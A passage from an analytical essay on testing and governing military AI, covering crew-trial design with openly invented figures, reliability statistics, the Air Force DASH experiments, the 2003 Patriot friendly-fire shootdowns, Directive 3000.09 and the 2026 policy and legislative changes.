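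Each crew flies six missions: two without the agent, two with the agent as delivered, and two with an agent in which the testers have planted errors. Crews fly one mission of each pair in good conditions and the other under jamming, with a broken data link, at the end of a long working day. On missions without the agent, they keep all their usual equipment, including the radar's ordinary automatic modes, because comparing the agent with a needlessly limited radar would exaggerate its benefit.

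The testers vary the order of the missions from crew to crew. If every crew flew without the agent first, practice alone would improve results on the later missions, and the testers would wrongly credit the agent. Testers also need several sets of launcher positions of similar difficulty, and should use each set equally often with and without the agent.

The testers need to plant errors because a good agent may not make enough of its own. If it makes a serious error once in 50 missions, the 48 missions with the agent as delivered will probably contain about one, too few to measure how crews respond. So the testers make the agent report a decoy as a launcher, skip a valley, or keep the radar pointed at the ground while a fighter approaches. They plant only two errors per mission, because crews who saw an error every few minutes would start checking everything. They leave the missions with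 planted errors out when they compare results with and without the agent, since those errors would make the agent look worse than it is.

Here are some invented results:

| Measure | Good conditions | Jamming and fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found without the agent (out of 10) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Launchers found with the agent as delivered | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Planted errors the crews accepted | 6 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
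| Correct actions the crews overrode | 2% | 9% |
| Average takeover time after an error | 5 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Change in crews' workload rating with the agent (0–100 scale) | −12 | +8 |

Averaged over both conditions, crews found 5.3 launchers with the agent and 4.5 without it, an 18 percent improvement, but the whole gain came from good conditions. Under jamming, crews let half of the agent's errors through, cancelled more of its good decisions and worked harder. A commander might therefore use the agent in good conditions and order crews to switch it off when jamming starts. The results should also include the number of aircraft lost, because a crew can find more launchers by taking more risks.

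The average takeover time covers only the errors that crews caught. Under jamming, they never took over in half of the cases, so the 14-second average makes them look more effective than they were. The share of errors that crews corrected before the damage was done would be a better measure. Testers can add a trust questionnaire, but it can't replace the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong overrides.

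Some of these differences could be luck. Suppose the gain from the agent varies between crews with a standard deviation of 2.5 launchers. With 24 crews, the standard error of the average gain is 2.5 ÷ √24, or about 0.5, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.1 launchers either side of the average. The gain of 1.8 in good conditions is then probably real, since its interval runs from 0.7 to 2.9. With only six crews, the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.4, and the testers couldn't rule out that the agent made no difference.

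Under jamming, the average loss of 0.2 launchers is well within the margin of error even with 24 crews, so the testers can't tell from the number of launchers alone whether the agent helps or hurts. The accepted errors are the better reason for caution, and the testers should probably spend any extra money on more jammed missions.

The testers should also repeat some of the missions in real aircraft, with milder errors, to see whether crews take over about as quickly as they did in the simulator.

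### How many trials prove reliability

Comparing crews with and without the agent shows whether it helps on average. Testers need many more trials to measure how reliably the team avoids a rare disaster, such as mistaking a friendly vehicle for a launcher.

Suppose a team succeeds with probability R on every trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect another. Its chance of succeeding n times in a row is Rⁿ. A team that is 90 percent reliable will get through ten trials without a failure about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so ten straight successes are weak evidence that a team is more than 90 percent reliable.

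To show reliability R with confidence C, testers need a run of successes so long that a team with reliability R or lower would have at most a 1 − C chance of achieving it. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, this is ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.99) = 229.1, so the team needs 230 trials without a failure. At the same confidence, other numbers of trials show the following:

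| Trials, all successful | Reliability shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 21 | About 90% |
| 230 | 99% |
| 2,302 | 99.9% |

One success, such as ARTUµ's U-2 flight, shows only that an agent is at least 10 percent reliable, so it can't rule out an agent that fails nearly nine times in ten. The X-62A's 21 test flights would show at least about 90 percent reliability if all of them had succeeded with an unchanged agent, but engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

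Requiring zero failures can also reject a good system. A team that is 99.9 percent reliable has about a 21 percent chance of failing at least once in 230 trials. Testers can reduce this risk by running 158 more trials, for a total of 388, and allowing one failure. That test still shows 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, and the same team would fail it only about 6 percent of the time.

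If each trial is a real flight and the testers manage three a week, 230 trials take nearly a year and a half. In simulators, 24 crews could finish them with an average of fewer than ten missions each. That workload is feasible, but the approach depends on the simulator being realistic enough.

Changing the software weakens the evidence. If developers retrain the agent after 115 successful trials and the new version passes another 115, each version has shown 98 percent reliability, whereas 230 successes with a single version would have shown 99 percent. If they retrain it after every ten successful trials, each version has shown only 79 percent. Testers can combine the trials if they have good reason to think that an update did not change the relevant behaviour, but they often lack such a reason with a learned agent.

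Hand-picked scenarios can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose the testers run 230 trials by flying each of 23 scenarios ten times, and the team does much the same thing each time it repeats a scenario. The testers then have closer to 23 independent trials than 230, and 23 trials show about 90 percent reliability. Repeating missions with the same few crews causes a similar problem, because the results may depend on how good those crews are.

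Testers may also leave out the conditions in which the agent fails. If a fifth of wartime missions involve jamming and none of the trials do, testers learn nothing about that fifth from 230 successes. The team could be 99 percent reliable without jamming, fail every time with it, and succeed in only 79 percent of missions overall. Choosing difficult scenarios helps testers find faults, but the failure rate in those scenarios isn't an estimate of the failure rate in war. To estimate that, testers should draw missions at random from a list that reflects the expected war, though the estimate may be wrong if the enemy fights differently.

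### The Air Force's battle-management experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared battle managers working with and without AI. Battle managers direct aircraft and match them to targets. The AI only gave advice and controlled no sensors or weapons, so the experiments are human-machine teaming only in the broader sense of the term.

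After the first experiment, in the spring, the colonel leading the project said that machine support could dramatically speed up decisions and improve them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

The second experiment, DASH 2, took place in July. Six industry teams and one military team watched battle managers work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools to help the managers choose the best available weapon for each target. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools. The third experiment, in September, covered broader battle plans, such as how a bomber should approach its target and what support it would need. British and Canadian operators took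 part too.

| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all usable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under 1 minute, 97% usable with the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from the DASH 2 figures that the AI produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that some of the plans weren't completely viable and that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. If a person takes a minute to check each plan, producing and checking ten plans takes a little over ten minutes, and the AI's speed advantage drops from 400-fold to about fivefold.

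The mistakes were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon that didn't allow for cloudy weather. A busy battle manager could easily miss that error. He blames the two-week deadline, which left too little time to build in checks, and says a tool for real operations would take longer to develop.

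The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. These statements are compatible with Claude's, because people make bad plans too. If DASH 3 is any guide, matching human performance isn't a high standard, since more than half of the human plans there were unusable.

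Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 plans per problem, more than anyone can check during a battle. A tool that offered the three best options and explained how they differed would probably be more useful.

The DASH 3 results are more impressive because the AI's plans were better as well as faster. However, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the 97 percent figure only for the best tool and compares it with typical human performance. With seven teams competing, the best tool was probably somewhat lucky as well as good. It would be fairer to compare it with the best human crew or to test it again on new problems. The paper also doesn't report how many plans the evaluators judged or what standard they used.

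The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 is therefore a poor test of whether the tools had learned to avoid Claude's infrared mistake.

The published figures also describe the AI's output more than the team's. An operational tester would want to know how many of the plans that crews finally chose were good, with and without AI, and how many bad AI plans the crews accepted. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2 and could perhaps answer some of this, but the announcement gave no such figures. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that she was sceptical at first and came to trust the tools more, although she rated some of their plans as only "about 80% solutions". Her caution seems sensible,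 but one operator's account doesn't show that the others were equally careful.

### Does testing delay useful weapons?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 79 major US weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Such delays harm crews, who go on using worse equipment in the meantime. If the Air Force had spent another few years testing its automatic ground-collision avoidance system before fielding it, some of the pilots the system saved would probably have died.

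Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made speed a priority, saying in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also told staff the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks. Lawfare quotes the AI strategy's position that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

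The strategy also sets a target for the armed forces to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That target suits general-purpose models more than radar agents. Testers would have to run nearly eight trials a day to complete 230 in 30 days, which would leave no time to fix anything.

Testing may get too much blame for delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) concluded that tests often only reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans years earlier. The GAO wanted programmes to bring in testers sooner, test in repeated short cycles and get regular feedback from users, which could speed up development and improve testing. By August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of the GAO's 13 recommendations, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

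### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E. He argued that the office did redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memo cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

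The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists posts that add up to 89. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people, including 82 civilians, actually worked at the office. By January 2026, the number of authorised civilian posts had risen from 30 to 45.

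The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts don't account for the whole drop. The remaining staff still have more to do, because there were between two and three programmes per civilian post before the memo and there would be nearly four with 45 posts, without the contractors who used to help. Staff told the GAO that they had to cover fields they didn't know well, and cited gaps in electronic warfare expertise. That expertise is particularly relevant to testing a shared radar, since someone has to judge whether the jamming is realistic.

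The armed services run most of the tests themselves and still can, but the cuts weaken the outside check on whether a test was fair. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, describes its staff helping the services choose a good sample of test flights within budget. He predicted that the smaller office would "unquestionably fail". William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, argued that programme managers and manufacturers can't be relied on to judge their own tests.

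Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was more ambivalent, calling the office valuable but burdensome. He thought scaling it back might make some sense because its role had grown over the years. That is a reasonable argument for shrinking the office, but not necessarily for removing its contractors within a week. Staff told the GAO that for about two months they could not access the central store of test data, which a contractor managed.

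The GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It identified no such weapon, but that is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people will document fewer shortfalls whether or not the weapons get worse.

Outsiders also have less information about testing. The office used to publish annual reports on major weapons, but it took all of them off its website, and in August 2026 members of Congress demanded to know why, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Congress had already responded to the cuts by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the Pentagon wasn't complying.

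DOT&E would have to extend Manual 5000.101 to cover reinforcement learning, which is difficult technical work. Shrinking the office may speed up some programmes, but it also makes their testers less likely to have rules written for learned agents soon.

### CNAS's proposals

Two months before the cuts, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed ways to improve the testing of military AI. At the launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that the race with China could lead the armed forces to neglect testing and discover on the battlefield that their systems don't work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that he also said an enemy will try to counter these systems.

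CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) mostly recommends doing work earlier, when mistakes are cheaper to fix. Operators would join developers near the start of a programme, somewhat like Wood's handlers. Testers, operators and programme managers would keep revising what they measure, because a good technical score may not lead to a good result in the field. Developers would also consider early on whether operators can understand the system, since crews may avoid using it if they can't follow its tactics, however brilliant.

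CNAS also wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI that is hard to test, so that testers are less likely to miss "hidden AI". Under its proposals, the Pentagon would identify such systems by the features that make them hard to test, rather than argue over what counts as AI. It would also turn broad ethical principles into things testers can measure, and give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools. These tools seem especially valuable, because hundreds of simulated trials are of little use if the simulator is wrong.

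Another proposal would adapt test safety rules to uncrewed systems. Losing a drone is expensive, but it doesn't kill a pilot, so testers may be able to accept more risk and run more trials. They would still have to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. None of the recommendations sets a number of trials or a minimum level of reliability. That is probably right for advice that covers everything from image software to fighters, but it leaves each programme to make the hardest decision, which is how much testing and reliability is enough.

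CNAS (2025) followed up in May with a report on autonomous systems from different companies working together. Human pilots can fall back on training, intuition and a radio call when a plan goes wrong, whereas autonomous systems must be programmed in advance to coordinate. Testers therefore can't assume that two agents will work well together, even if each has passed with its own crew. Ten different agents make 45 possible pairs, and after an update to any one agent, the test results for its nine pairs may no longer hold.

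## Weapons: past failures, human judgment and approval to field

If an agent points a radar at the wrong valley, the pilot can usually correct it within a few seconds, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. The operator may also have very little time to object, because many defensive weapons are designed to stop threats that arrive within a minute or so.

The law of war requires a judgment that a hit rate doesn't measure. An attacker may aim only at military targets, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software that recognises trucks might classify an ammunition truck the same way in an empty field and outside a clinic, but a commander might lawfully attack it only in the field. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on how much the ammunition matters to the battle that day.

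During the 2026 war in Iran, a strike on a school beside a naval base killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken US strike on a girls' school that the military had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date. These accounts don't establish that AI contributed, but a test that counted hits on assigned targets would have scored such a strike as a success.

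### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of shared control over a weapon involve the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks objects on radar and classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew can approve each shot or put the system in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it. The Patriot's software followed hand-written rules.

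On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler second query. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

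The board traced the mistake to several earlier decisions. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just the threat expected from Iraq, and were broad enough to include a Tornado. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

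On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the screen showed an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None*. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, so it couldn't fire. An officer at battalion headquarters saw the track and told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer apparently meant only to prepare for a shot.

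The missile crew chose to fire on the Tornado, so having humans in the loop did not prevent the deaths of its aircrew. The system fired on the F/A-18 without anyone approving the shot, and requiring approval might have saved that aircraft.

### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and had certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures were meant for heavy missile attacks and were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

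As a rough illustration, suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real missile. In 41,000 sorties it would raise about four false alarms as well as nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 200 missiles, the same software would have raised about 204 alarms, of which only 2 percent were false. A crew that fired at every alarm would be right 98 percent of the time in that war, which is the kind the designers expected, but only 69 percent of the time in the war the crews fought. Crews who trusted the software as much as the designers' expectations justified would therefore have trusted it too much, even though its error rate was the same.

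John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for about 35 years, blamed much of the crews' trust on training and on the Army's response to its own tests. By his account, operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews to expect it. Training relied heavily on drilling the correct sequence of actions and gave crews little practice at deciding whether the machine was wrong.

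In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for CNAS, Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, which is perhaps the most useful lesson of the two cases. Testers had found the fault before the war, so better testing wouldn't have prevented the deaths unless someone had also acted on the results.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. These include operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its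 software may find the targets, track them and choose when to fire.

A US version of Centaur, the agent that cued a Gripen pilot to shoot, would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as the pilot selected the targets. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, even those that look for targets for missiles launched by others, so it doesn't cover ARTUµ.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. A specific target group might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 40 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres.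 An operator who approved an attack on one formation may not have meant to approve a search of the whole area, which could contain other vehicles that look similar.

Under the directive, all these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack at sea and a drone over a town call for different arrangements, but a vague standard is also hard to fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

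### No rule that a person must approve every shot

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. Its definitions cover weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, and it sets out how to approve them. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, lists the supposed requirement among the myths about US policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz said when the Pentagon issued the revision, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

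Commanders can exercise judgment earlier instead, when they decide where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must stop the attack or ask an operator for more input.

A defence official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling NOTUS that, according to the directive, people had always stayed in the loop when the armed forces used autonomous systems. The directive doesn't require this, though the statement may be close to the truth as a description of practice for offensive weapons. Just Security knows of no reports that the US has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon hasn't directly denied doing so. The Pentagon could also change its practice without changing the directive.

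### Testing and retesting

Weapons must go through realistic developmental and operational tests against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods in response to the weapon. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. The definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines, so both Patriot shootdowns would clearly count as failures.

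The directive sets no minimum reliability, but it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on such thresholds. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than avoiding all risk by never firing. The Pentagon's operational testing manual can't supply a minimum for weapons that use reinforcement learning, because it excludes them for now.

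After the first operational tests, developers must test every further change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The tests required depend partly on the weapon's "operating states", such as searching, tracking or firing. A new state requires its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testers to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

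This works well for hand-written software, whose states an engineer can list, but it may work less well for a learned agent. Retraining could change which vehicle the agent picks while searching without changing its states or the permitted moves between them. The general rule on changes would still apply, but a tester who looked only for new states would miss this change.

The directive also requires that developers be able to reprogram weapons quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Speed matters because a weapon that misclassifies friendly aircraft needs a fix within days. But each fix also needs testing, and an armed force in a hurry may not test it thoroughly.

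### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that trained operators can readily understand its controls, that lawyers have reviewed it and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or data.

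Most weapons that people and software share today don't need this review:

| Weapon | Operator's part | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets | No |
| Autonomous, defending bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against equipment such as missiles | Supervises and can stop it | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | May have none after activation | No |
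| Other autonomous weapons | May supervise or have none | Yes, twice |

For bases and crewed platforms, the defensive exemption covers only attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to approve each shot. The Patriot would probably not need the review in either of the modes in which it killed friendly airmen. It is semi-autonomous when crews approve each shot, and a supervised defensive weapon when it runs in automatic mode against missiles. The exemption is reasonable because missiles leave little time for approval and armed forces have used such defences for decades. Exempt weapons must also still pass legal reviews and tests. But the exemption assumes that defensive weapons threaten mainly equipment, and the Patriots killed three men whose aircraft the software had treated as equipment.

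An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those covered by the earlier approval. That word is open to wide interpretation. For example, a retrained agent might behave differently in fog even if its algorithm and mission haven't changed.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the important AI measures in the previous year's defence act.

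The review's effectiveness is hard to judge because so little about it is public. CSIS has called it extremely rigorous, but a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that required review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been reviewed.

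In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The survey covered a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, not all of which are weapons, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Monitoring is how anyone would find out that a fielded weapon had started making new mistakes. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

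### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

The memorandum gives only broad guidance. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. That definition works well for a radar agent, but a weapon may kill someone before anyone can correct it. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the public text promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would conduct it.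 The text also doesn't repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for autonomous weapons as of 2 December without mentioning a new version. A revision could exist without being public, as the April targeting doctrine did until June.

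### The case for speed

The administration argues that slow approval also leads to deaths. In the memorandum, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. When Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said that war was changing faster than the process to support it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If an enemy can change its drones every few weeks, a defence that takes years to approve may be useless by the time it arrives.

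The rules for weapons that shoot down or jam drones show what this could mean in practice. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record a "risk of inaction" whenever a request to use these weapons is delayed or denied. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds details from the department's announcement. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. Officials can give temporary or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk, and they should reuse test data from comparable cases. The services won't repeat a safety review for the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

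Some of this is sensible, since repeating an identical review wastes time and delay is a risk. But the incentives seem to favor approval. An official who refuses a request must write down the reason and send it to a task force, while the announcement mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. For learned software, a lot will depend on whether officials count retraining as a material change. If they don't, they could reuse a safety review that was done before the agent was retrained.

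### Gallego's objections

A week after the presidential memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth, arguing that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews would make autonomous weapons more likely to kill US troops, allies or local civilians. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on weapons in their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

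His most original argument is that an enemy could try to cause an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians or friendly troops. US forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and they might lose that permission after a single bad accident. The Patriots misclassified two aircraft when nobody was trying to fool them. An opponent who knew which flight paths looked like a missile's could do more harm, perhaps by disabling an aircraft's transponder so that the Patriot would fire on it. Testers would have to look for such tricks deliberately, since they may never occur in ordinary trials.

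Gallego hadn't seen the revision he was objecting to, and the memorandum did call for rigorous testing, so his letter is better read as a list of things to check than as a criticism of the new rules. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he hadn't heard back. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to care about reliability, but he still thought Congress should put the role of human judgment into law.

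### Testing rules in the defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do roughly that in its version of the annual defence bill, which it approved in June. The bill would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law, with requirements for testing, standards for human judgment, a list of prohibited uses and a central repository of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense (2026). NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to use a nuclear weapon, and bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

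The bill largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A few days earlier, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers military AI more broadly. NOTUS credits Gillibrand with some of the provisions in the committee's bill.

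The main advantage of a law is that the Pentagon can't rewrite it in 90 days. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave NOTUS the best argument against too much detail: new technology may make a policy outdated within six months. A law could avoid this by specifying who must test and report, while leaving the methods to the testers. The bill seems weakest on human judgment, because it would give the directive's phrase legal force without describing what that judgment would look like.

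The incident repository could be the most useful part. If Hawley is right, the Army knew about the Patriot's misclassifications before 2003 but didn't warn crews in a useful form. A shared record would make such a failure harder to excuse if it includes near misses as well as deaths, and if crews and trainers can read it.

Another provision might weaken independent testing. It would allow a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is similar, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants it running by October 2027. A command created to field these weapons quickly shouldn't also make the final decision on whether they are ready. The Pentagon's central test office exists partly to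 prevent this, but Hegseth has cut it sharply.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House's version of the bill separately requires updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Congress was still working on the final text in early December. Support for the new command looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

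### Does a person in the chain guarantee control?

Officials often answer critics of AI weapons by saying that a person is always involved. The official who spoke to NOTUS added that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This is a sound rule about who should answer for a mistake, but it doesn't give the operator any more power to prevent one.

People do sometimes stop a machine's mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he had a second source of information, ground radars, which had found nothing to confirm the warning. By contrast, the crew that shot down the Tornado had a screen and an unanswered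 radio query to go on, and had been trained to shoot quickly.

In the earlier example, the Patriot's software misclassified about four of 41,000 friendly sorties as missiles. Suppose a person reviews every alarm. If that person has an independent source of information and catches nine mistakes in ten, the expected number of mistaken shots falls from 4.1 to about 0.4. If the person sees only what the software shows and catches one mistake in ten, it falls only to 3.7, even though both arrangements have a human in the loop. A second officer looking at the same screen would probably not help much either.

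More time helps only if it brings new information. In the Tornado's case it probably would have, since the aircraft's path was about to change. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The crew couldn't easily weigh these risks in a minute, but their commanders could have done so before the war by estimating how many such missiles Iraq was likely to fire and how many friendly aircraft would fly past. Narrower criteria and a working data link would have helped the crew much more than an instruction to be careful.

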